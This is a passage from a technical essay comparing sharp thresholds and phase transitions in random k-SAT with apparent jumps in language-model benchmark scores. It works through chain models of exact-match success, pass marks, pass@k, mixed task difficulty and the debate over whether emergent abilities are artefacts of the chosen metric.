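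Percolation also undermines one argument in the 2010 paper. Zweig and colleagues wrote that clauses don't interact, since each one rules out the same assignments whatever the other clauses are. But the links in percolation are independent too, and Zweig and colleagues themselves use percolation as an example of a real transition. Collective behaviour can come from how independent parts combine. In the small 2-SAT formula with x, y and z, neither (x or y) nor (not x or y) fixes the value of y, but together they force it to be true.

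Still, the term "phase transition" would cover too much if it included every sharp threshold. Duminil-Copin shows that every monotone property of random networks has a sharp threshold, provided the property doesn't depend on the points' labels. He uses "sharp" more loosely than the k-SAT literature does, requiring only that the window's width shrink to zero, not that it shrink relative to the threshold's location. But even under the stricter definition, "at least half of all possible links are present" has a sharp threshold, and this property is equivalent to the coin example. His word "often" allows for such cases.

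The 2010 paper ends with an example from magnetism that supports the stricter view. In a standard model of a magnet, each atom points up or down. As the magnet cools through a critical temperature, one direction, say up, becomes more common and the magnetisation grows continuously. At first, the atoms that point down still form an infinite connected cluster. At some lower temperature this cluster breaks up, and the probability that it exists drops suddenly from 1 to 0. Physicists generally recognise only the transition at the critical temperature, so someone who tracked only the cluster of down atoms would place the transition at the wrong temperature.

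This raises the question of whether anything else changes at the point where the yes-or-no answer flips. Zweig and colleagues hoped that physicists who study disordered magnets would take it up. Nobody appears to have published a direct reply, although most of the relevant evidence was already in print.

### What else changes at the 3-SAT threshold

One candidate is the least number of clauses that any assignment violates, which is zero for a satisfiable formula. Monasson and colleagues use it as the energy of the formula, by analogy with a physical system that settles into its lowest-energy state. In large formulas, this minimum per variable is zero below the threshold and positive above it. Adding one clause raises the minimum by at most 1, so the per-variable value rises continuously from zero, much as the size of the giant cluster does in percolation.

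Zweig and colleagues reported that they could find no quantity related to satisfiability that behaved this way. They had concentrated on the number of solutions, which is zero for every unsatisfiable formula, whether it has one unavoidable violation or a million.

The same test gives a different result for the coupon collector. Suppose there are n = 1,000,000 kinds of coupon. After half of n ln n draws, about 1,000 kinds, or 0.1%, are missing. After nine-tenths of n ln n draws, about four are missing. The missing share is negligible long before the threshold and barely changes when the last coupon turns up, so a complete collection is almost the same as one that lacks a single coupon.

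Another marker is the backbone, the set of variables that have the same value in every optimal assignment. An optimal assignment violates as few clauses as possible, so below the threshold the optimal assignments are the solutions.

Below the threshold, the backbone can't contain a fixed share of the variables of a large formula. Suppose it contained half of them. A new random clause would involve three backbone variables with probability 1/8, and all three would then have the wrong value for that clause with probability 1/8. One new clause in 64 would therefore rule out every solution, and adding a few hundred clauses would almost certainly make the formula unsatisfiable. In a formula with a million variables, a few hundred clauses barely change the density, so the formula must already have been at the threshold.

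Monasson and colleagues found that in 2-SAT the backbone's share of the variables grows continuously from zero as the density rises above 1, while in 3-SAT it jumps from zero to about half at the threshold. The satisfiability probability drops from 1 to 0 in both cases, so we can't tell which kind of transition took place from the probability curve alone.

To locate the change, they studied mixed formulas in which a fraction p of the clauses have three alternatives and the rest have two. The backbone grows continuously up to about p = 0.41 and jumps at larger p. In the continuous range, the threshold is at 1/(1 − p), exactly where the two-alternative clauses alone would make the formula unsatisfiable. The median amount of computation needed to solve formulas at the threshold grew roughly in proportion to the number of variables for p = 0, 0.2 and 0.4, but exponentially for p = 0.6. A program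 that makes one wrong early guess about a backbone variable may have to search a huge part of the tree before correcting the mistake.

The evidence for the backbone's jump was good but incomplete. The simplest form of the replica method gave a 3-SAT threshold of 4.60, well above the measured value, and Monasson and colleagues said that an accurate calculation would need a more complicated form. They also counted frozen variables directly in formulas small enough for a computer to find all the optimal assignments. The results fitted the prediction, but they considered these samples too small to extrapolate to infinite size.

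There is a proof for a related marker, the spine, which Istrate studied in *Phase transitions and all that*. The spine is a set of literals (variables or their negations). A literal belongs to the spine if some satisfiable selection of the formula's clauses forces it to be true. For example, y is in the spine of any formula that contains the clauses (x or y) and (not x or y).

Istrate proved in 2002 that for every k ≥ 3 the spine jumps. Below the threshold, the fraction of variables in the spine goes to zero as formulas grow. Wherever almost all large formulas are unsatisfiable, the spine almost always contains more than some fixed fraction of the variables, however close the density is to the threshold. Bollobás and colleagues had already shown that in 2-SAT the spine grows continuously.

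The proof starts from an unsatisfiable formula and removes clauses until removing any one more would make the remainder satisfiable. Suppose a clause in this minimal core contains x. Without that clause the core has solutions, but x must be false in all of them, since a solution with x true would satisfy the whole core. So the other clauses force "not x", which therefore belongs to the spine. The same reasoning applies to every variable in the core. Chvátal and Szemerédi had shown that in large random 3-SAT formulas such a core always involves at least a fixed share of the variables, so the spine must be large too.

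The spine meets the demand for an independent marker reasonably well. Its definition mentions satisfiability, but a formula can be unsatisfiable and still have a tiny spine. For example, eight clauses that rule out every setting of the same three variables make a formula unsatisfiable but put only six literals in the spine. Random 3-SAT formulas instead acquire a huge spine, which is a fact about their structure. Zweig and colleagues thank Istrate for comments on their drafts but don't discuss the spine. When Istrate wrote, nobody had proved that the 3-SAT threshold converges to a fixed density. The 2026 proofs establish this, so the jump in the spine now has a definite location too.

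### Transitions that leave the satisfiability probability at 1

Physicists have also found transitions at lower densities, where nearly every large formula still has a solution. In *Gibbs states and the set of solutions of random constraint satisfaction problems* (2007), Krzakala, Montanari and colleagues calculated how a formula's solutions are arranged, measuring the distance between two solutions by the number of variables assigned different values.

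At low densities, nearly all solutions belong to a single group. At the clustering transition, this group splits into a huge number of separate clusters, and moving from one cluster to another requires changing a fixed share of the variables at once. As the density rises further, the number of clusters falls. At the condensation transition, a few of the largest clusters come to contain most of the solutions.

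Montanari, Ricci-Tersenghi and Semerjian (2008), in *Clusters of solutions and replica symmetry breaking in random k-satisfiability*, give these densities:

| k | clustering | condensation | satisfiability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.86 | 3.86 | 4.267 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 9.547 | 9.931 |
| 5 | 19.16 | 20.80 | 21.117 |
| 6 | 36.53 | 43.08 | 43.37 |

In 3-SAT, clustering and condensation occur at the same density, so a few large clusters hold most of the solutions as soon as clusters form. For every k in the table, the last clusters vanish at the satisfiability threshold. Just below that threshold, each cluster still contains many solutions. The loss of solutions is sudden, unlike in the toy model, because a few extra clauses can eliminate whole clusters.

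Clustering can be detected without asking whether a solution exists, by measuring how much the values of distant variables in a random solution reveal about a chosen variable. The distance between two variables is the smallest number of clauses that link them. Below the clustering density, distant values carry almost no information about the chosen variable, but above it they carry some however far away they are. In 4-SAT this long-range dependence appears with a jump at a density of 9.38, while in 3-SAT it grows continuously from zero at 3.86.

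A plot of the satisfiability probability shows none of this, because the probability is close to 1 on both sides of the clustering threshold. In 4-SAT, even the number of solutions gives no sign of clustering. The typical logarithm of that number, divided by the number of variables, is smooth at the clustering threshold of 9.38 clauses per variable and has an irregularity only at condensation. A flat success rate can therefore hide a real transition, and so can a smooth continuous measure of the wrong quantity.

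The densities in the table come from the cavity method, not from proofs. Mézard and colleagues proved in *Clustering of solutions in the random satisfiability problem* that a clustered phase exists for k ≥ 8, but the most studied cases have smaller k.

Krzakala and colleagues also tested whether condensation makes a practical difference. Their program used belief propagation to estimate how often each variable is true among all the solutions, fixed the variable with the most lopsided estimate, simplified the formula and repeated. On 4-SAT formulas at a density of 9.5, between clustering and condensation, it found a solution about 40% of the time, and it did about as well at 9.0. At 9.7, just past condensation, it failed, although almost all large formulas at that density still have solutions.

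## How can steady improvement produce a jump in success rate?

If we treat answer length as the counterpart of the number of variables in k-SAT, we can ask whether a benchmark jump gets sharper as answers get longer. Answering this requires a formula for how success depends on both length and scale. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed one in 2023 to show how a model that improves steadily could seem to gain an ability suddenly.

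### The chain model

The formula assumes that a model's loss on each token falls smoothly with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law in the number of parameters as an illustration, but the argument is the same for training computation, C:

loss = A/Cᵃ

A and a are positive constants that depend on the task, and a larger a means faster improvement. With a = 1/3, for example, eight times as much computation halves the loss. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of p, the probability that the model gives to the correct token,

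p = exp(−A/Cᵃ),

which climbs gradually towards 1. Now suppose that a correct answer has L tokens, that the model gets each one right with probability p, and that its errors are independent. The whole answer is then right with probability

pᴸ = exp(−LA/Cᵃ).

Such an answer is a chain, because one wrong token is enough to break it. For an answer of 50 tokens, the formula gives:

| chance that each token is right | chance that all 50 are right | average number of wrong tokens |
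|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 8% | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 0.05 |

As p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the success rate grows more than a hundredfold. The last column, L(1 − p), comes from the same answers but falls in proportion to the error rate, so it shows no jump. It is close to the token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

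The formula also explains why the rise seems to start suddenly. Each time the loss halves, the new success rate is the square root of the old one. With repeated halvings, a model that succeeds once in 100 million attempts goes to 0.01%, then 1%, 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. If a = 1/3, each halving takes eight times as much computation, so the steps are evenly spaced on the usual logarithmic horizontal axis. But the first two steps, which raise the success rate a millionfold, barely show on a plot that runs from 0 to 100%.

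The jump still matters to someone who needs the whole answer. The essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* argues that many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require several steps in a row to succeed, and that one mistake can throw off the rest. People often can't break such a task into predictable pieces before solving it, so some quantity may improve smoothly without anyone knowing to measure it.

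### How wide the jump is

The chain formula also gives the width of the transition window. The success rate is 10% when LA/Cᵃ equals −ln 0.1, or about 2.303, and 90% when it equals −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The loss therefore has to fall by a factor of 2.303/0.105 ≈ 21.9, and since the loss is proportional to 1/Cᵃ,

C₉₀/C₁₀ ≈ 21.9^(1/a),

where C₁₀ and C₉₀ are the amounts of computation at which the success rate is 10% and 90%. The length L has cancelled out. It affects only where the jump happens, because the computation needed for any given success rate grows in proportion to L^(1/a). With a = 1/3, an answer ten times as long needs 1,000 times as much computation, but the success rate still takes a roughly 10,000-fold increase to go from 10% to 90%.

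Longer answers therefore move the jump without narrowing it, so the threshold is coarse, unlike the sharp threshold in k-SAT. The same factor of 22 appears in the chance of getting at least one head in many coin flips. A wrong token corresponds to a head, and the answer is right when no token is wrong.

The choice of horizontal axis can hide this. *Emergent abilities and grokking* plots the chance that k coins all land heads against the chance for a single coin, and the curve gets steeper as k grows. Similarly, the window for a 50-token answer runs from p = 0.955 to 0.998, while the window for 500 tokens runs from 0.9954 to 0.9998, about a tenth as wide. But this axis compresses all the small error rates into a narrow range next to 1. Measured as an error rate, each window covers a factor of about 21 or 22, and this ratio is the relevant measure of width if computation reduces errors by factors.

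The width depends heavily on a. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They found that the negative logarithm of the success rate was close to A/Cᵃ, which is the chain formula with L absorbed into A. In a second fit, they gave the number of parameters and the amount of training text separate exponents. If both grow as the square root of computation, as in their main experiments, the exponents for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, give an a between 0.33 and 0.41. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% would then take three to four orders of magnitude more computation. For HumanEval, a programming test, a is between 0.15 and 0.19, and the same rise would take seven to nine orders of magnitude.

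A good fit is not evidence that these benchmarks consist of chains, because the same formula also fitted multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick an option. Krajewski and colleagues say they can't yet explain why the formula works.

If a jump is much narrower than 21.9^(1/a), though, a chain with steadily improving steps can't be the whole explanation. This test requires a separate measurement of a, for example from the error rate on single tokens, because some value of a will fit any two success rates. GPT-3's success rate on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% with nearly 14 times as much computation. Under the chain model, the loss per token fell about elevenfold, which requires an a of about 0.93, more than twice the value for GSM8K. GPT-3's errors on single digits may have fallen unusually fast, or something other than a chain may have been involved, but two scores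 aren't enough to tell which.

The chain model also assumes steady improvement. If the error rate on single tokens dropped suddenly at some scale, the success rate would jump there too. So the model shows that steady improvement can produce a jump, but finding out whether it did requires looking at the individual steps.

### Pass marks

Some tests tolerate errors. Suppose a task has N independent parts, the model gets each one right with probability p, and it passes if at least 90% of the parts are right. This works like the earlier example with coins, so the threshold is sharp. For a pass mark s, the range of p over which the chance of passing goes from 10% to 90% has a width of about

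2.56 √(s(1 − s)/N),

The following table compares a pass mark of 90% with a chain, assuming that the error rate on each part falls as C^(−1/3).

| rule for success | error rate at 10% success | error rate at 90% success | increase in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of 100 parts right | 2.3% | 0.11% | about 10,000-fold |
| all of 10,000 parts right | 0.023% | 0.0011% | about 10,000-fold |
| at least 90% of 100 parts right | 15% | 7% | about 9-fold |
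| at least 90% of 10,000 parts right | 10.4% | 9.6% | about 1.3-fold |

The two rules differ so much because they allow different numbers of errors. In a long answer, whatever its exact length, the error rate falls across the window by a factor of 22 if no errors are allowed, 7.3 if one is allowed, and 2.2 if ten are allowed. A chain allows no errors at any length, but a pass mark of 90% allows ten errors in 100 parts and 1,000 in 10,000, so its window narrows as the answer gets longer.

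*Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply as the typical jump passes one metre. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhilin Zhao (2026) describes the success rate more generally as the probability that a continuous score exceeds a threshold. The less the score varies between attempts, the more steeply the success rate rises. An athlete whose jumps were all the same height at any given stage of training would go straight from never clearing the hurdle to always clearing it.

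So a jump that is too narrow for a chain to explain may come only from a pass mark. Nothing about the model has to change at 90%, just as nothing about a coin changes when heads become the majority. An ordinary benchmark score doesn't have this problem because it is the share of questions the model got right, with no pass mark. Adding more questions of the same kind makes that score more precise but doesn't make the curve steeper.

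### Multiple choice, small tests and missing models

A multiple-choice answer is usually graded 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives 36% to the correct option and 40% to a wrong one, and a slightly larger model gives 44% to the correct option and 36% to the wrong one. The grade goes from 0 to 1. If we treat the question as having two outcomes, the correct option or any other, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the correct option, and it only improves from 0.41 to 0.31.

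On a single question, this rule produces a jump with no width. The curve for a whole benchmark is more gradual the more the questions differ in the scale at which the correct option takes the lead. If those scales are all very similar, the success rate can rise much faster than a chain would allow, even though the model gives only one answer per question.

Krajewski and colleagues correct multiple-choice scores for guessing so that they can be compared with scores on other tests. They subtract the chance score and divide by the largest possible gain over chance. With four options, the chance score is 25%, so a score of 40% becomes (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20%. The correction makes the curve start at zero but doesn't remove any jump in it.

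Small test sets hide early progress. With 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%, so a model with a true success rate of 0.5% scores exactly zero about 61% of the time. With 2,000 questions it would get about ten right. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as a limit on resolution, which is one divided by the number of questions. Low resolution cuts off the beginning of the curve, so the rise seems to start abruptly from zero, but it doesn't change how much computation the model needs to go from 10% to 90%.

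One remedy is to keep sampling until the model succeeds. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) introduces PassUntil, which generates answers to a question until a fixed number are correct and estimates the success rate from the number of attempts. The method can detect a success rate of one in 100,000, but each success then takes about 100,000 attempts. To save computation, the paper's experiments stop after one or two successes. This makes the estimate for a single question rough, because the number of attempts needed for a first success has a standard deviation about as large as its mean. The method also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing soon produces a correct answer.

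Large gaps in size between models can make a gradual rise in success rate look like a jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family, they had access to versions with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The last two differ by a factor of 26. If computation grew by the same factor, the success rate of a chain with a = 1/3 would rise from 10% to 46%, and the plot would have no points in between.

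### Several attempts at each task

Researchers often let a model try each task k times and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. They call this measure pass@k. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

For small q this is roughly kq, so 100 attempts turn a success rate of 0.1% into nearly 10%. To estimate pass@k, researchers generate n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, count the s correct ones, and calculate the share of all groups of k answers that contain at least one correct answer:

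1 − C(n − s, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of ten answers is correct, half of all groups of five contain it, so the estimate for pass@5 is 50%. Substituting q = 0.1 into the first formula would give 41%, and on average this shortcut underestimates pass@5.

Repeated attempts make rare successes visible, but they also change the shape of the curve. On a chain task, q = exp(−LA/Cᵃ), and pass@k starts to rise when q is around 1/k. For large k, LA/Cᵃ is then about ln k + 2.25 at a pass rate of 10% and ln k − 0.83 at 90%. The increase in computation between the two is

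C₉₀/C₁₀ ≈ ((ln k + 2.25)/(ln k − 0.83))^(1/a).

With a = 1/3, the window spans about a sixfold increase in computation for 100 attempts and a 2.6-fold increase for 10,000, compared with 10,000-fold for a single attempt. The jump also comes earlier, since pass@100 reaches 50% with about 1/370 of the computation a single attempt needs. As the number of attempts k grows, the chain's coarse threshold becomes sharp, although the window narrows only as fast as 1/ln k, the same rate as in the coupon collector problem.

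These numbers are for one task, or for many equally hard ones, but tasks in real benchmarks vary far more in difficulty. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on 128 problems from GSM8K. They fitted the negative logarithm of pass@k with a power law in computation plus a constant. The exponent rose from 0.121 for one attempt to 0.375 for 10,000, so more attempts did make the curve steeper. But even with an exponent of 0.375, raising the pass rate from 10% to 90% would take about 3,700 times as much computation, compared with 2.6 times in the example.

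For one attempt, the fitted constant was about 2. Taken literally, this would cap the success rate at e⁻², or about 14%, regardless of the amount of computation. Much stronger models have passed that level, so the fit describes the Pythia models but can't be used to estimate the width of the whole jump. For 100 attempts, the constant was nearly zero.

A mixture of easy and hard problems probably explains much of the difference between 3,700 and 2.6. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines how pass@k changes with the number of attempts, k. On each problem, the negative logarithm of pass@k falls exponentially with k, as it should for independent attempts. The average over a benchmark improves much more slowly because the benchmark includes many problems that the model almost never solves. Pass@100 and pass@10,000 therefore depend on different problems, and the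 problems do not all become solvable at the same scale.

### Uneven steps, correlated errors and retries

The chain model gives every token the same chance of being right. If some tokens are harder than others, the width of the jump stays the same as long as all their losses fall with the same exponent a, because only the sum of the losses matters. If longer tasks make every token harder, the jump moves further to the right than L^(1/a), but its width still doesn't change.

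Steps do seem to get harder in longer tasks. GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit sums right. If it had been equally reliable on every digit, however long the sum, it would have got roughly 74% of four-digit sums and 69% of five-digit sums right. It got about 25% and 10%. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested two open reasoning models on tasks where every step could be checked. In four experiments planned in advance, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the drop came from the models having to look things up in longer lists.

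*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested the chain model by giving nine models, all well behind the best of 2026, tasks with different numbers of steps. In 28 of 36 pairings of model and task type, a constant success rate per step fit the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop. In most of the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some number of steps and then failed.

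The drop was clearest when a model had to follow a hidden trail by making its own tool calls. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with eight steps. If every step were equally reliable, it would have succeeded in 76% of runs with sixteen steps, but it succeeded in 13%. Across long runs of all kinds, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and models rarely recovered from a mistake.

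Mittal also projects a 42% success rate on eight-step tasks from an average reliability of 0.61 per step. A single chain with that reliability at each step would succeed only about 2% of the time (0.61⁸). An average over models and tasks with very different reliabilities could still be 42%, because the most reliable combinations would often succeed over eight steps.

Correlated errors leave more answers error-free than independent errors do at the same average error rate. If a 50-token answer contains five independent errors on average, the success rate is 0.5%. If the errors come in bursts of ten, the average is half a burst per answer, and about 61% of answers contain none. Bursts of a fixed size have the same effect as shortening the answer, so they move the jump to smaller models without changing its width. In the extreme case, where the tokens in an answer are either all right or all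 wrong, the success rate equals the per-token accuracy p, regardless of the answer's length.

The results for pass marks and repeated attempts depend more on errors being independent. The window for a pass mark shrinks only because independent errors average out over many parts. If one misunderstanding can spoil half the parts at once, the window eventually stops shrinking as N grows. Likewise, if the model makes the same mistake on every attempt, pass@k is barely higher than the success rate for a single attempt.

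The ability to notice and redo a bad step reduces the width instead. Suppose the model reliably detects each wrong step and gets one more independent try at it. The error rate per step drops from ε to ε², so the exponent doubles from a to 2a. With a = 1/3, going from 10% to 90% success then takes about 100 times more computation, rather than about 10,000 times more. For a task with 50 steps, the success rate also reaches 50% with roughly 600 times less computation. An agent that can correct its own work could therefore show a much steeper jump than one that can't, even if both improve at the same rate on single steps. The same calculation applies to each part of a task with a pass mark, and a model that corrects itself within an attempt also needs fewer attempts for a given pass@k. All this requires the model to recognise its mistakes, which Mittal's agents rarely did.

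### Tasks of different difficulty

A benchmark curve is an average over tasks, and each task may have its own jump. With a = 1/3, the jumps for 10-token and 1,000-token answers are a factor of a million apart in computation, so a benchmark with answers of every length in between rises far more gradually than any one of its tasks. The same happens with pass marks and multiple-choice questions. Even if each task flips from failure to success at its own exact scale, the average rises slowly when those scales are spread out.

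*EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 long tasks from ByteDance, provides an example, although it tracks performance against the time an agent has worked on a task, not training computation. On single tasks, some agents improved gradually, while others made no progress for hours and then improved suddenly. Yet the average over all tasks followed a smooth S-shaped curve almost perfectly, and the fit improved steadily as more tasks were included.

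Mixed difficulty can also mislead people about how the risk of failure changes during a single task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the chain idea to task length, measured by how long the task takes a human. If an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, its success rate falls exponentially with length, and the tasks it completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Later analyses found that success falls more slowly than this on long tasks, and some interpreted this as evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

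Ruiqi Zhao proved that the data don't support that conclusion. A mixture of tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve, because the very long tasks that agents still complete are mostly the easy ones. Even a risk that grows during each task can produce it. Success rates from single runs aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

Repeated runs can show how much an agent's chance of success varies between tasks. An agent that succeeds in half of all runs on a benchmark will succeed twice in a row on 25% of the tasks if each gives it a 50% chance, but on 50% if it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. Ruiqi Zhao cites an earlier analysis of data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, in which all runs of the same task by the same model had the same outcome in 83% of cases. Independent runs would have produced about 60%. The tasks therefore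 differ a lot in difficulty for a given model, even after allowing for their length.

Mixing tasks usually makes a curve smoother, but Zhilin Zhao describes an exception. If a model gets worse at easy questions while it gets better at hard ones, the two changes can cancel out. For example, if half the questions are easy and success on them falls from 60% to 40% while success on the hard ones rises from 10% to 30%, the average stays at 35%. Once success on the easy questions recovers, the average climbs quickly. Only separate scores for the two groups would show the earlier progress on the hard questions.

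Because tasks vary in difficulty, a gradual rise in a benchmark score doesn't show that the model improved gradually on any particular task. But a rise much faster than a chain allows needs a further explanation, such as a pass mark, retries or a change in how the model works.

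## Do reported jumps vanish when the metric is changed?

The chain model shows that exact-match scoring can turn steady improvement into a jump, but not that it caused the jumps in published benchmarks. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic and the BIG-Bench results, and then tried to create jumps in image models. Researchers who replied mostly accepted the measurements but disputed what followed from them. Random k-SAT is also relevant to this dispute because its formulas have been used as test questions for language models, and accuracy on those questions can jump for reasons unrelated to the model.

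### The tests of 2023

The arithmetic test used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public. The researchers had each model multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples before every question. Under exact match, success on answers of four or five digits rose in the way earlier papers had called emergent. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of corrections an answer needs, the models improved gradually with size.

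They also wrote more test problems to detect rare successes. On the longer test, every model beat chance, even under exact match, and the success rate fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the chain model predicts.

The longer test is the stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a new metric. It shows that the small models could sometimes do the task, but beating chance here takes very little skill. The sum of two four-digit numbers can take about 18,000 values, so a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts is right about 18 times as often as random guessing and is still useless as a calculator. The edit-distance result comes from only four models, with a wide gap in size between the largest two. An abrupt change within that gap would not show up in either metric.

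Most other models with reported jumps were not open to the public, so the researchers relied on published BIG-Bench results for them. To find jumps, they used a formula from the BIG-Bench team that divides the range of a model family's scores by the typical step from one model to the next. The typical step is the square root of the median squared step. If five models of increasing size score 0, 0, 1, 2 and 80%, the range is 80 points, the typical step is 1 point and the result is 80. If they score 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, the result is 4.

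High values appeared under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. The researchers also checked a list of jumps hand-picked by Jason Wei, first author on the 2022 paper on emergent abilities. The list included only four metrics, and two of them, exact match and the multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. If they accounted for nine-tenths of all scores, about nine-tenths of the jumps would involve them even if the metric made no difference. Comparing metrics on the same task avoids this problem. The researchers did this with Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs BIG-Bench had published. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, and the jumps disappeared when they scored the same outputs by Brier score.

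Schaeffer and colleagues also warned that some jumps may be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, which they combined with about 40 metrics and 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at about a million, although these figures multiply to only 88,000. Either number is large enough for a few curves to jump by chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the jump in arithmetic, though, because it appeared in both GPT-3 and LaMDA.

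Nobody had reported jumps in image models, so the researchers tried to produce some. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly. When they counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a fixed cut-off, the share of rebuilt photographs jumped. In other networks, accuracy at recognising handwritten characters rose gradually with size, but it jumped when the researchers gave credit only for getting several characters right together.

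These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump by itself, but not that metrics created the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in their discussion that the previously claimed emergent abilities were likely to be a mirage, but that language models might still have others.

Schaeffer was less careful in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. He said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't support that. They address how sharp the jumps were, and none of them involved forecasting a larger model's performance from smaller ones.

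### Exact answers and partial credit

Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks giving it partial credit is unhelpful and any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. The computer scientist Boaz Barak's argument about tasks with many steps, in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, supports the same conclusion.

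Both are right about what makes an answer useful. But usefulness can change abruptly even when the model improves gradually. In Barak's comparison with an athlete, clearing the hurdle decides the race, but the last centimetre of jumping height comes from the same training as the centimetre before it. So the reply gives a good reason to use exact match as a benchmark score, but only weak support for treating a jump in that score as a change in kind.

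Wei's complaint about arbitrary credit is stronger than the example of 37 suggests, because some partial-credit rules rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose the correct sum is 10,000 and each digit is one token. Then 90,000, which is off by 80,000, has an edit distance of 1, while 9,999, which is off by 1, has an edit distance of 5.

Edit distance can also improve when a model learns something that barely helps it get the whole sum right. A model that writes five random digits gets 4.5 of them wrong on average. If it learns to add the last digits of the two numbers and still guesses the rest, the average falls to 3.6. It has learned nothing about carrying, and its chance of getting the whole sum right has risen from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000.

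The Brier score has a similar weakness. Suppose a small model answers two-option questions by picking an option at random and giving it a probability of 90%. Its squared error is 0.01 half the time and 0.81 the other half, so its Brier score averages 0.41. A larger model that gives both options 50% scores 0.25, which is much better. Both models are guessing, and the larger one scores better only because it is not overconfident, so a smooth curve between the two would not show progress on the task.

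The objection doesn't apply to every continuous metric. When a question has a single correct answer and the model draws each token according to its own probabilities, the chance of producing exactly that answer is

e^(−total loss),

where the total loss is the sum of the losses on the answer's tokens. This holds whether or not the errors are independent. If the total loss falls from 11.5 to 6.9, the success rate on that question rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The loss is therefore the success rate itself on a logarithmic scale, with no partial credit involved. It is less helpful when there are many acceptable answers, or when the model writes out pages of reasoning first, because then no single string of tokens counts as the right one.

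Wei also points to tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then suddenly improves, and doubts that any change of metric would make such a curve smooth. The chain model can't explain the fall under exact match, because the chance of getting every token right can't drop while each token becomes more reliable. But a multiple-choice grade can fall even as the model gives the correct option a higher probability. Suppose the probability of the correct option rises from 30% to 35%, while that of the most popular wrong option rises from 28% to 40%. The grade drops from 1 to 0, but the Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.42. So a dip isn't always evidence that a model got worse at the task.

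Wei lists tasks where performance still jumps when measured by loss or partial credit. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also attributes some, but not all, reported jumps to the choice of metric.

### Whether the jump was predictable

Finding a smooth metric after a jump doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the jump. In Quanta Magazine (2024), the computer scientist Tianshi Li pointed out that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

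Wei argued that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if researchers could extrapolate it to a larger model and convert the result into an exact-match score, but had seen no substantial evidence that this worked. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Other behaviour, according to Wei, was unpredictable even from models trained with half the computation. Barak similarly doubts that knowing a future model's exact loss would reveal which tasks it could do that a model trained with a tenth of the computation could not.

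The chain model shows how such a forecast can go wrong even if its assumptions hold. Suppose a small model has a loss of 0.4 per token, so it gives each correct token a probability of 67%, and the task needs 50 tokens. Its success rate is then about two in a billion. For a model with 1,000 times as much computation, the chain model predicts a success rate of 8% if the loss falls with computation C as C^(−0.3), and 28% if it falls as C^(−0.4). This modest difference in the exponent would hardly be visible among small models, but it more than triples the predicted success rate, which is enough to make the skill usable.

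The chain model's assumptions may also fail. GPT-3's accuracy on sums fell much faster with their length than a constant reliability per digit would allow, so a chain model calibrated on three-digit sums would have badly overestimated accuracy on five-digit sums. A smooth metric makes forecasting difficult rather than impossible, because it changes while exact match is still zero. Whether the forecast succeeds has to be tested separately, since rescoring old answers can't show it.

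### Emergence without a jump

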